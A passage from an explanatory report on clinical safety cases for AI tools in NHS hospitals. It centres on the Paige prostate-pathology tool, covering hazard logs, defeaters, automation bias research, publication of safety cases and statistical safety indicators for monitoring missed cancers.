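The February 2026 revision cut the number of questions by 25%, and NHS England (2026) told hospitals and suppliers to retire the old form by 6 April. Most of the cuts seem harmless because other NHS checks already cover the removed questions. NHS England also removed parts of the clinical safety section that overlapped with medical device law, so a reviewer of an AI device may need a second form, the Pre-Acquisition Questionnaire, for complete information. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* reported that the clinical safety officer named on the form no longer needs to have taken NHS Digital's training.

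A completed DTAC form shows a hospital that the manufacturer has the expected documents and that the product meets national minimum standards. The guidance is clear that the form does not settle whether the product suits that hospital. The hospital may ask supplementary questions as long as they don't duplicate the form, so a laboratory could ask how an AI tool performs with its own stain.

Tools that a hospital builds for itself may get less outside scrutiny. They must meet the same standards, but the hospital can skip a separate DTAC assessment if it checked them through its own governance during design and build. If it later offers a tool to another organisation, even free of charge, it becomes a manufacturer and must supply the documents on request.

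NHS England is exploring a central repository for DTAC documents and a certification scheme. It does not currently endorse any outside certifier. With a repository, hospitals would not each have to request the same files, but it would do little for the public if only buyers had access.

### Following one control to its evidence

Suppose a safety officer at another hospital reads the Paige safety case and wants to know whether training protects patients from a missed cancer. Training is a good control to examine because Jia and colleagues list it against all eight hazards.

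Hazard H1 is easy to find, and training mainly concerns one of its two causes, model error. Besides the out-of-focus slide in the table, the safety officer can find other situations elsewhere in the paper that the training should cover. Earlier research linked missed cancers to glands that look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous. Samples that are broken up or too close together on a slide can produce a faulty tissue map.

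The paper describes the control, which is training, in much less detail. It calls the training "extensive" but does not state how long the course is, what it covers or who must take it. For the hazards involving the tissue map and the Gleason score, pathologists also learn how often these failures occur. Since the team had no operational data, the trainers may have used the manufacturer's figures, but a reader can't tell.

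A reviewer would next look for evidence that training works, but the team left this branch of the argument unfinished. Attendance records would show only that the sessions took place. It would be far more convincing to give trained pathologists slides that the tool had got wrong and count how many errors they caught.

If the hospital produced evidence from elsewhere, the safety officer would have to ask whether it applies to the hospital's own use of the model. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* tested Paige's detection module on 1,876 core biopsies from Yale Medicine, a US academic centre, without adjusting the model to the site. Paige does not adjust the model for NHS hospitals either, so the results are relevant. But at Yale a trainee and a specialist reviewed most biopsies, and difficult ones were discussed at a regular conference.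 In the NHS trial, one pathologist typically reviewed each case unless they asked for a second opinion. Yale's results can help to show how often the model misses cancer, but not whether a pathologist working alone would notice the cancer it missed.

Browning and colleagues later collected more relevant evidence. In the second-read phases of their study, they recorded and resolved disagreements between the pathologist and the tool before the final report. These records could show how often the tool led a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis. They would be less useful for concurrent reads, because the pathologist makes no unassisted diagnosis to compare.

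The last items to check are the residual risk and who accepted it. Jia and colleagues rated the residual risk for H1 as moderate and called it acceptable, without saying whether they relied on mitigation or on the benefits. They say the tool had to pass internal validation and then departmental and trust-level governance, but they don't name anyone who accepted the risk for the hospital. According to 8foldgovernance's *What is DCB0160*, top management approves the clinical safety case report under DCB0160, so the hospital's file should identify someone. The paper is a research article, and the file may well be more complete. An outsider with only the paper can trace the control from the hazard to its description, but needs to request documents to check further.

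### What a summary leaves out

Even a reader who has the official report may miss a lot by reading only the summary. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for an NHS information standard rather than an AI tool, counts 34 potential hazards in its executive summary and classes nine of them as "implementation issues". The summary doesn't identify the nine, so a hospital manager would need to read the later chapter on transferred hazards to find out what they are.

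Sometimes the details are in another file. The safety report for the NHS Standards Directory's *Core Information Standard* summarises each hazard in a table and puts the full log in a separate spreadsheet. The online text still contains a drafting note to include the log's web address.

The Paige table is more detailed than either summary, but it omits things that a working hazard log would normally contain. It has no columns for the owner of a control, its status or the date of the last review, and it doesn't give the risk before the controls. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the published rating of "low" how much the hospital depends on the controls. A lapse in one of them is more worrying if the probability of a missed cancer would be high without the controls than if it would be low anyway.

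Test results can reveal even more, as a safety argument for an artificial pancreas shows. This device measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts their insulin automatically. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) wrote an argument for the part of the device that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. They trained a small neural network on data from simulated patients. The simulator produced 30 virtual patients, but the researchers removed ten whose data included impossible negative glucose values.

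Bagheri and colleagues set an error limit of 12 mg/dL for a network that predicts glucose, and its average error (root mean squared error) was 3.03 mg/dL. A summary could reasonably have reported that the network met its accuracy requirement, but its predictions broke every rule of physiology they checked, such as a limit on how far glucose can move in five minutes. They checked these rules with formal verification, a mathematical method that covers every input within a range rather than a sample. They then narrowed the ranges and chose thresholds by trial and error until some versions of the rules held. A rule that held for one network did not necessarily hold for a larger one.

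They also disclosed that the data contained no exercise and that they had left undeveloped the claim that the predictor is safe once built into a device. They concluded that the data met their requirement to include patients with frequent high and low glucose. That seems generous, since 99.75% of the readings were in the normal range, but a reader can object only because they published that figure.

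### What the public can read

No rule in England appears to require a manufacturer or hospital to publish a safety case. Manufacturers supply DTAC forms on request, and DCB0129 concerns the organisations that receive the product. This may change because the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

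European Union law comes closer, because Article 32 of the EU's medical device regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and the highest-risk class of devices. According to *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance*, a guide from BSI, a company that certifies devices, the summary must include both favourable and unfavourable data and highlight residual risks and how the manufacturer has dealt with them. Readers can use these summaries to compare competing products. Because the summary is about the device, it would not cover a fault in how one hospital connected it.

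Some organisations publish safety documents voluntarily. Medicus' *Clinical Safety Case* page lets anyone download a report on its safeguarding functions, a hazard log and a test traceability report. The files date from late 2022, so they may no longer describe the current software. NHS England also publishes the report and hazard log for its Booking and Referral Standard on the standard's *Clinical safety* page, and tells suppliers and care providers to copy any transferred risks into their own logs.

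Others publish tools for writing safety cases. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* is a starting point for a hospital to record local factors, local controls and residual risk. The Open Health Technology Foundation's *SAFETY.md* project provides templates for storing clinical safety documents next to the software's code, which should make it easier to spot a code change that nobody has assessed. Neither is a completed safety case, and a template can make it easy to produce a document without thinking much about the hospital.

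Most public examples of safety cases for AI are academic. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a safety case in Wales. The tool, made by the Danish company Corti, listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. Operators miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

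Sujan and colleagues planned to analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements for the AI, and test the system in a simulated call centre. They had already identified a language problem at the Welsh service, which takes calls in Welsh as well as English. Corti had trained the tool on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was testing it on British English. Few calls in Welsh involve a cardiac arrest, which leaves little data for training, so the safety case would need separate evidence that the tool could handle calls in Welsh.

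The protocol also cites a Danish trial in which the AI recognised cardiac arrests better than operators did, but operators who had its help did not improve significantly. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for results from the operator and tool together. The protocol is useful to other ambulance services, but it is a plan and does not contain the finished argument or the test results.

The Paige paper is still the fullest of these public examples for an AI tool in clinical use.

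### Adding explanations of the model to the file

The documents described so far contain little about why a model produces a particular result. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding this information through the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework, which has five checkpoints: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and surveillance after release. At each one, the manufacturer or hospital would add explanations of the model's behaviour to documents that NHS standards already require.

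Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. First, SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, indicates that the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The hazard log records the risk that the model might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms. Retraining on additional data improves the balance. The safety case then includes explanations of individual predictions, made with a second method, LIME, as evidence that the model's reasoning fits normal physiology.

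This would give a reviewer something new to examine, and might expose a hazard that an overall accuracy figure does not show. But a low weight for lactate does not prove that the model misses patients. Lactate may overlap with other inputs, or doctors may rarely measure it until they already suspect sepsis. Someone would still have to count the missed cases, and the example gives no accuracy figures from before or after the retraining.

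Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME can give different results depending on how the analyst samples the data, and that nobody has tested the framework in a live NHS setting. He describes the explanations both as corroborating evidence and as core safety evidence. The first, more modest description seems right. Either way, his advice to store each explanation with the exact version of the model and data would help a reviewer check that the explanation belongs to the software in use, though they could not reproduce it without access to the model.

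### Should safety cases be public?

If safety cases were published, the second hospital to install a tool could start from the hazards that the first one found. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that researchers studying digital safety in the NHS want ways to identify standard deployment hazards and their causes. Publication also lets people with no stake in the product check the reasoning. For example, anyone can now compare Jia and colleagues' risk ratings with the figures that Browning and colleagues published a year later.

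Manufacturers' main objection is commercial. Whitton wants rules that protect intellectual property, and warns that manufacturers may give the UK a lower priority if compliance becomes too burdensome or unpredictable. These concerns are a good reason to keep design details and code private, but a weaker reason to hide the hazards. Two Paige employees co-wrote a paper that lists ways their product can fail, while Paige's much longer development log remained unpublished. However, companies that volunteer probably have the least to hide.

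Security is a narrower concern. A full safety file may describe how patient data moves between named systems and what happens when a connection fails, which could help an attacker. Reviewers can still follow the clinical reasoning if hospitals leave out these details. Jia and colleagues published a simplified diagram of the data's route that was enough to explain how a result might reach the wrong patient's record.

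Defensive writing is the most serious problem. A clinician who expects lawyers and journalists to read the hazard log may describe a danger more vaguely or leave out a doubt. BSI warns that manufacturers may find it difficult to reconcile strict objectivity rules for a public summary with their marketing, legal and commercial interests. Rules can require manufacturers to include unfavourable data, but people could still keep unrecorded worries to themselves. Mawson's complaint about tick-box compliance suggests that confidentiality doesn't guarantee frankness either. There seems to be no good evidence on how much publication would reduce candour.

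A reasonable compromise would be to publish the hazards, the controls, the residual risks, a summary of the evidence and the role of the person who accepted each risk. Hospitals and independent assessors would get the full log. The public would have to trust that the summary matched the log, so an assessor who had read both should confirm that it did.

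## How the reasons behind a control are challenged

After tracing the controls in a safety case, a reviewer still has to decide whether to believe the argument. Most controls sound sensible, and "are you sure?" is too vague to get a useful answer. Reviewers get better answers by naming the exact point where the reasoning could be wrong.

### Where an argument can fail

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim they want to establish. A critic can therefore challenge the claim, the evidence, or the argument that connects them.

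A hospital might claim that contextual launch, the link that opens a patient's AI results from that patient's record, prevents mismatched records. Its evidence might be a test in which staff opened 200 cases and found the right results every time.

- To attack the claim, a critic looks for a patient whose link opened someone else's results. One such patient is enough to show that the claim is false as written.
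- To attack the evidence, the critic might show that staff tested an older version of the software, or picked only simple cases.
- To attack the step, the critic accepts the test but points out that a pathologist could leave one patient's results open while moving on to the next patient's record. Every link works, and the pathologist still reads the wrong result.

Reviewers can easily miss a faulty step in the reasoning because every statement in the document is true. Someone who checks only the paperwork will find the test report in order and move on.

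Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater, a term they took from philosophy. In *Eliminative Argumentation*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015) call a defeater rebutting if it contradicts the claim, undermining if it casts doubt on the evidence, and undercutting if it casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. They think confidence should grow as people eliminate defeaters, rather than as they add supporting evidence. In the example, another 200 successful tests of the link would not remove the doubt about results left open on the screen.

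### Recording a doubt and its answer

*Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out an approach for recording doubts in the safety case, so that they aren't lost when a meeting ends, as they usually are. Someone attaches each doubt, called a defeater, to the element it challenges. The team then investigates it like any other claim, with its own argument and evidence.

If the doubt is justified, the team has to change the system or weaken the claim. If it isn't, the team records why and keeps both the doubt and the answer in the file. If the team can't tell, it can leave the defeater open, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why it is too small to affect the decision.

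Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) argue in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that keeping answered doubts in the safety case helps later developers and assessors. A new reviewer can challenge the existing answer instead of raising the same doubt again. If the answer fails, the original doubt applies again.

The process needs a stopping point, since anyone can think of another doubt. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the team can stop when it is confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This is demanding, and someone still has to judge what counts as credible.

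GSN, the diagram notation the Paige team used, can also show doubts. Version 3 of its community standard (2021) includes a "dialectic" extension, which lets a critic draw a counter-argument in the same diagram, link it to the element it challenges, and mark that element as defeated if the challenge succeeds. The Paige diagram does not use this extension. Its diamonds mark missing evidence, but they don't show why a control might fail or which doubts the team has already considered.

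### The wrongly marked spot: a challenge in full

The severity rating for hazard H3, a benign spot marked on a correctly flagged slide, is a good one to challenge because Jia and colleagues published both their reason for it and the best evidence against it. They rated the severity negligible because they judged, from their experience of the deployment so far, that the pathologist would still find the cancer even in the worst credible case. That depends on pathologists searching the rest of the slide, which the team assumed but did not measure.

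The evidence against the rating comes from the simulation by Raciti and colleagues, who used a version of the tool without the tissue map. Sixteen pathologists each read 610 slides, first alone and then immediately again with the tool's output, which gave 9,760 pairs of readings. In four pairs, each from a different pathologist, the pathologist changed a correct "cancer" to "benign" even though the tool had correctly flagged the slide. Raciti and colleagues thought the pathologists had probably entered the wrong answer by mistake. On one of the four slides, however, the tool had marked the wrong place, so that pathologist may have looked there, seen healthy tissue and decided the alarm was false.

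The defeater is therefore that a pathologist who sees a benign spot may call the whole slide benign and miss a cancer elsewhere on it. Jia and colleagues reply that the tissue map now guards against this. They also concede that they observed the tool for a limited period, and that they would have to revise the severity if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the tissue. A record of the challenge might look like this:

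| Doubt | What it attacks | Answer so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathologist changed "cancer" to "benign" after the tool marked a benign spot | The claim that a wrong spot does negligible harm | The tool had no tissue map then, and the pathologist may have entered the wrong answer | Partly answered |
| The team used the tool for a limited time and had no figures on wrong spots | The evidence from experience | The team would revise the rating if pathologists became less vigilant | Open |
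| The detection model produces both the spot and the map, so both could be wrong on one slide | The step from "there is a map" to "the pathologist will find the cancer" | None in the paper | Open |

Jia and colleagues use patient B to illustrate that pathologists rarely rely on the spot alone. The spot was wrong in his case, but the map covered his tumour. This example doesn't settle the matter, because his other samples also contained cancer, and missing it on this slide would probably not have changed his overall diagnosis.

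A more basic problem is that the team used different assumptions for different hazards. They assumed that the pathologist would also miss the cancer when they rated the severity of a missed cancer (H1), but that the pathologist would find it when they rated H3. If they had treated H3 like H1, its severity would be significant, and the overall risk in the matrix would be moderate instead of minor. The hospital would then have to reduce or justify the risk. It could probably do so, but the minor rating doesn't require it to.

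Later results are somewhat reassuring. Browning and colleagues compared pathologists' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI output in 386 cases. Two diagnoses changed, both from benign to something more serious. None changed from cancer to benign, but with just over 290 cancer cases, the true rate of such changes could still be up to about 1%. More importantly, these results are for whole cases, and the spot was presumably in the right place in most of them.

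To settle the question, the hospital needs to find slides that contain cancer but where the tool marked a benign spot, and record whether the pathologist still reported cancer on each one. Slides from patients with no other cancerous slide matter most. Such slides may be rare in routine work, so it would be quicker to collect them from several hospitals and randomly assign pathologists to read them with or without the tissue map, in both second and concurrent reads. If pathologists using the map missed no cancers in 300 readings, the miss rate would probably be below 1%. The hospital should decide beforehand what miss rate would make it raise the severity.

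It should also repeat the test once pathologists are used to the tool. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found a precancerous polyp in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than exposure to AI may have caused the fall, but the fall is the kind of gradual change that Jia and colleagues say would undermine their rating.

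### Does the clinician catch the mistake?

The Paige safety case lists "pathologists should make the final decision" as a control for every hazard except late output. This makes clear who is responsible, but it reduces risk only if pathologists notice the tool's mistakes and are willing to overrule it. Jia and colleagues left the question of whether they do to future work.

Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering ultimately relies on falling back to a responsible human operator. They list whether that fallback is meaningful among the uncertainties of AI systems. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers usually study it by deliberately showing clinicians incorrect advice.

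*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved performance overall, but the experts changed correct answers to wrong ones at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it appeared to make the errors worse.

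Training, another control on the Paige list, may not be enough to prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice. A chatbot's fluent explanation may be more persuasive than a mark on a slide, so the effect could be smaller for a tool like Paige's.

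Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. The largest effects come from an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested scores for mammograms. The most experienced radiologists scored 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

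The results for the Paige tool itself are much better. In the simulation by Raciti and colleagues, the tool wrongly flagged 22 benign slides, which the 16 pathologists read 352 times in total. They switched from a correct "benign" to "cancer" in only 12 of these readings, or about 3%. More often, they asked for more information. Across all the slides, after pathologists saw the tool's output, 341 wrong readings became correct or led to a request for more information, while 54 readings became wrong. Pathologists therefore seem to be a fairly good control on false alarms, at least when they have already committed to an answer.

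There is less reason for confidence when the tool flags nothing. All eight pathologists who completed the final survey by Browning and colleagues agreed that the tool did not generally miss suspicious areas, and as a group they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful output. The tool missed 17 cases in the study's two main phases, only two of which were definite cancers, so the pathologists' trust is understandable. But people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right, so Browning and colleagues warn about over-reliance and advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide.

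They also describe a case that raises doubts about whether the first read is independent of the AI. A pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign, and considered ordering immunohistochemistry to check. Knowing that the AI result would come next, the pathologist recorded the case as benign and waited. The tool flagged the area, and further testing confirmed a low-grade cancer. The outcome was good, but the pathologist had changed their behaviour before seeing any AI output. If the tool had missed the area, the patient might not have had further testing.

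Over-reliance is also hard to distinguish from a justified change of mind. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) reports on three specialist pathologists at two Dutch hospitals who used the Paige tool in routine work. After seeing the AI output, they changed the Grade Group in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with tumour and became more confident in their grading. But the study's reference standard was the pathologists' own unassisted opinion, so the results can't show whether the 30 changes were improvements.

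Jia and colleagues expect reliance on AI to vary a lot between individuals, and think researchers need to assess it in real clinical settings rather than simulations. That is a fair criticism of most of these experiments, since participants know that no patient will be harmed, but it applies equally to the simulated evidence that pathologists catch mistakes. A hospital could reasonably claim that pathologists catch most of the tool's false alarms in second reads. It has much less basis for the same claim about cancers the tool misses or about concurrent reads.

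### A challenge that changed the model

The Paige team could not alter the model, so its analysis could lead only to changes around the model. Yan Jia, the lead author, had more freedom in an earlier sepsis project, which is part of the doctoral thesis Jia (2021), *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*. The sepsis model recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from past patients' hospital records through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for choices that lead to good outcomes.

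A team of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers analysed the planned workflow with SHARD, the guideword method that the Paige team later used. One hazard they found was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, from a kinked line to unsuitable training data. One was that the doctor, who is also a safeguard against the hazard, accepts a sharp change recommended by the model because of automation bias.

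Jia then checked how often the model recommended such changes for 2,160 patients whose data had not been used to train it. A change counted as large if the dose moved by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one four-hour step to the next. The original model recommended at least one large change for 35% of the patients, whereas the doctors who treated them made at least one for 3%.

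In response, Jia gave the model information about how the dose had changed from the previous step and added a training penalty for large dose changes. The share of patients with a large change fell by more than three-quarters, to 8%.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with a large change | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

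The reward is a score based mainly on whether patients survived for 90 days, with adjustments for organ function and blood lactate. Jia estimated it from past records and did not test either model on patients. The original model had the highest score, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the model with by far the most sudden dose changes. The team found the problem by asking how the system could hurt someone.

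A reviewer could also challenge the modified model. Jia required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" but gave no number, and 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' rate. The 0.75 threshold also misses some large changes. The model chooses between five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between no drug and the highest level exceeds the threshold. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is almost as large but doesn't count. A reviewer should ask for the results at a lower threshold before accepting that the hazard is under control.

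### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to safety cases themselves. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias leads people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. She also complains that the literature on safety cases is largely opinion and advice on how to write them, with little evidence that they work.

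The standard example is the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a proper safety case would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and called the actual one a "lamentable job from start to finish". The Nimrod had flown for about 30 years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer.

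The Paige safety case is much more open about its gaps, and the team began by searching for hazards, as Leveson recommends. But the hospital was already using the tool when the team rated the eight risks and found them all acceptable with no further controls. That conclusion may well be right, but a reader can't take much reassurance from it alone, because one would expect the same conclusion from people who started out believing that the tool was safe.

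A common reply to Leveson is that someone independent should challenge the argument. This is of little use unless the reviewer also has the time and expertise to read the documents, and the authority to refuse sign-off. The Nimrod's independent adviser was the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. He still wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed calling them "risk cases", making them shorter, and having the people who operate the system do more of the work.

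The other reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the job. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby accept that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias, and regard sceptical debate as the best defence. A hospital could ask one member of the team to write defeaters, and require an answer to each before the system goes live. This should help, though authors can fill a safety case with weak objections that they know how to answer. Reviewers can check for this by asking whether any recorded doubt led the team to change a control, a rating or the system itself. Doubts clearly led to such changes in the sepsis project, whereas the Paige analysis led to no new control.

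### Do reviewers find the flaws?

Little research has looked at how the reasons behind a control are challenged. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined published safety arguments from air traffic management and nuclear waste disposal, and found enough faulty reasoning to classify it into types. The arguments came from organisations with a lot at stake, so flaws evidently can survive the usual checks. But the study can't show how many other flaws reviewers had already caught.

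For *How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Their most common methods for gaining confidence in a case were review by colleagues, defeaters and checklists. They also mentioned obstacles, including the extra work, inadequate guidance and the subjectivity of the results. Practitioners do therefore use defeaters, but that doesn't show that defeaters work.

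AI may make it easier to look for doubts. Gohar and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, asked large language models to find defeaters (reasons for doubt) in the safety arguments for two systems. The models found some that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones. Today's models are far more capable and would probably do better. Someone with clinical knowledge would still have to work out which of the suggested doubts matter in a particular hospital.

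None of these studies measured what share of the flaws in a safety case reviewers catch. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by planting a known set of errors in the claims, evidence and reasoning of a real safety case. They could then ask some clinical safety officers to review it in their usual way and others to write defeaters, and count how many of the errors each group found.

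## How claims in the safety case become things to measure

A hospital can settle some doubts about its safety argument only by counting what happens once the tool is in use. The Paige safety case gives missed cancers a "low" probability, defined as rare or unlikely, but a hospital would have to decide how many misses are too many before it could check that rating against a month of results. Jia and colleagues want hospitals to collect data on each hazard, log the AI output alongside the pathologist's final decision, and record the reason whenever the two differ. They propose no thresholds, so each hospital would have to choose its own.

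### From a claim to a safety indicator

A safety indicator is a quantity that staff measure in operation to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) build each indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure (the period or number of events over which someone counts). Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. If the acceptable risk of running off the side is one in a million taxi operations, the metric is the number of times this happens, the threshold is one, and the exposure is a million operations.

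A hospital also has to decide where the data will come from and who will respond to them. For missed cancers, the conversion could go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Take the claim and make it precise. "The tool rarely misses cancer" becomes "the tool misses no more than 3% of patients with cancer".
2. Choose the indicator. Here it is the share of patients with confirmed cancer for whom the tool flagged no slide.
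3. Name the data source, which is the tool's log matched to the final pathology reports.
4. Set the threshold and exposure, such as 13 misses in 257 cancers.
5. Name the person who acts, such as the lead prostate pathologist, and give them the authority to restrict the tool.

Making the claim precise takes the most judgement. The safety case describes performance on single slides, but the indicator above counts patients, because the serious harm occurs at that level. The tool could get noticeably worse on single slides before it missed many whole patients, so counting slides as well would give an earlier warning. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) call such early signs leading indicators and measures of actual incidents lagging indicators.

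Researchers often report grading accuracy as a weighted kappa score. Jia and colleagues warn that this could mislead a hospital if confusing Gleason patterns 3 and 4 does more harm than confusing 4 and 5. They want measures that reflect clinical harm, and they want the safety case to give the reasons for choosing them.

The table applies the same steps to four parts of the Paige argument. The thresholds are again invented.

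| Claim or assumption | Safety indicator | Data source | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer: the tool rarely misses cancer | Share of confirmed cancers in which the tool flagged nothing | Tool's log matched to final reports, plus second reads of some benign cases | 13 misses in 257 cancers | Lead prostate pathologist |
| Delayed output: pathologists can report without the AI | Share of results not ready when the pathologist opens the case, and extra time taken to report those cases | Time stamps in the laboratory system | 2% of cases in a week, or one extra day | Pathology IT manager |
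| Mismatched record: contextual launch opens the right patient's results | Number of results whose identifiers don't match the open record | Automatic comparison within the hospital's own systems | One | Clinical safety officer |
| Over-reliance: pathologists catch the tool's mistakes | Share of known AI errors that pathologists accept | Old slides that the tool got wrong, read as a test every six months | 3 in 50 | Clinical lead for pathology |

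The row on delays shows why it helps to start from the safety argument. The team rated late results as negligible because pathologists can carry on without them. Counting late results, as any IT department would, doesn't test that assumption, so the hospital also has to find out whether pathologists do carry on or leave the case in the queue until the AI result arrives.

Over-reliance is the hardest to measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists override rates and user response times as possible indicators, and a hospital could easily get both from its logs. But a falling override rate could mean that the tool has improved or that pathologists have stopped checking it. Testing pathologists on slides with known errors avoids this ambiguity, although they may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

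Some indicators should track the controls themselves. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safeguards to get more done, and nobody notices the added risk because nothing bad happens. In their example, an aircraft might be allowed to wander slightly further from the centreline so that more planes can use the runway. The drop in immunohistochemistry tests during the NHS study of the Paige tool may be an example of practical drift, or just a sensible saving. A hospital that counted only missed cancers would probably detect such drift much later than one that also reviewed a sample of the cases without an immunohistochemistry test.

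### How many cancers a hospital has to wait for

Suppose that a hospital's safety case assumes a miss rate of 3%, and that its laboratory confirms 20 prostate cancers a month. (Both numbers are invented.) The hospital wants to know if the miss rate doubles to 6%. It is willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of cancers needed is:

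n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) ÷ (0.06 − 0.03)]² ≈ 257

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At 20 cancers a month, the hospital would wait about 13 months to reach 257 cancers. It should expect about 8 misses by then if the rate is still 3% and about 15 if it has doubled, and would raise the alarm at 13. (Misses come in whole numbers, so the exact power of this rule is slightly lower, at about 77%.) The tool could therefore miss seven or eight extra cancers before anyone had good statistical grounds to complain, and the patients would depend on pathologists to find those cancers.

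If the tool has missed no cancers so far, the hospital can use the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n cancers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. After five months and 100 cancers without a miss, the hospital could be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%.

This is a demanding way to confirm the claim. A tool that misses exactly 3% of cancers has only about a 5% chance of detecting 100 in a row, and even one that misses 1% has only about a 37% chance. A hospital will therefore often be unable to confirm in the first few months that a good tool meets its target. The hospital should state this in the safety case instead of treating a lack of alarms as proof.

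A cumulative sum chart can give an earlier warning because staff update it after every case instead of waiting for a fixed total. Each confirmed cancer changes a running score, based on how likely the result is at a 6% miss rate compared with a 3% rate. A miss is twice as likely at 6%, so it adds ln(0.06/0.03), or 0.693. A detected cancer is slightly less likely at 6%, so it subtracts ln(0.97/0.94), or 0.031. Multiplying by 32 gives simpler scores of about 22 points for a miss and minus 1 for a detected cancer. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of detected cancers can't build up credit that offsets later misses.

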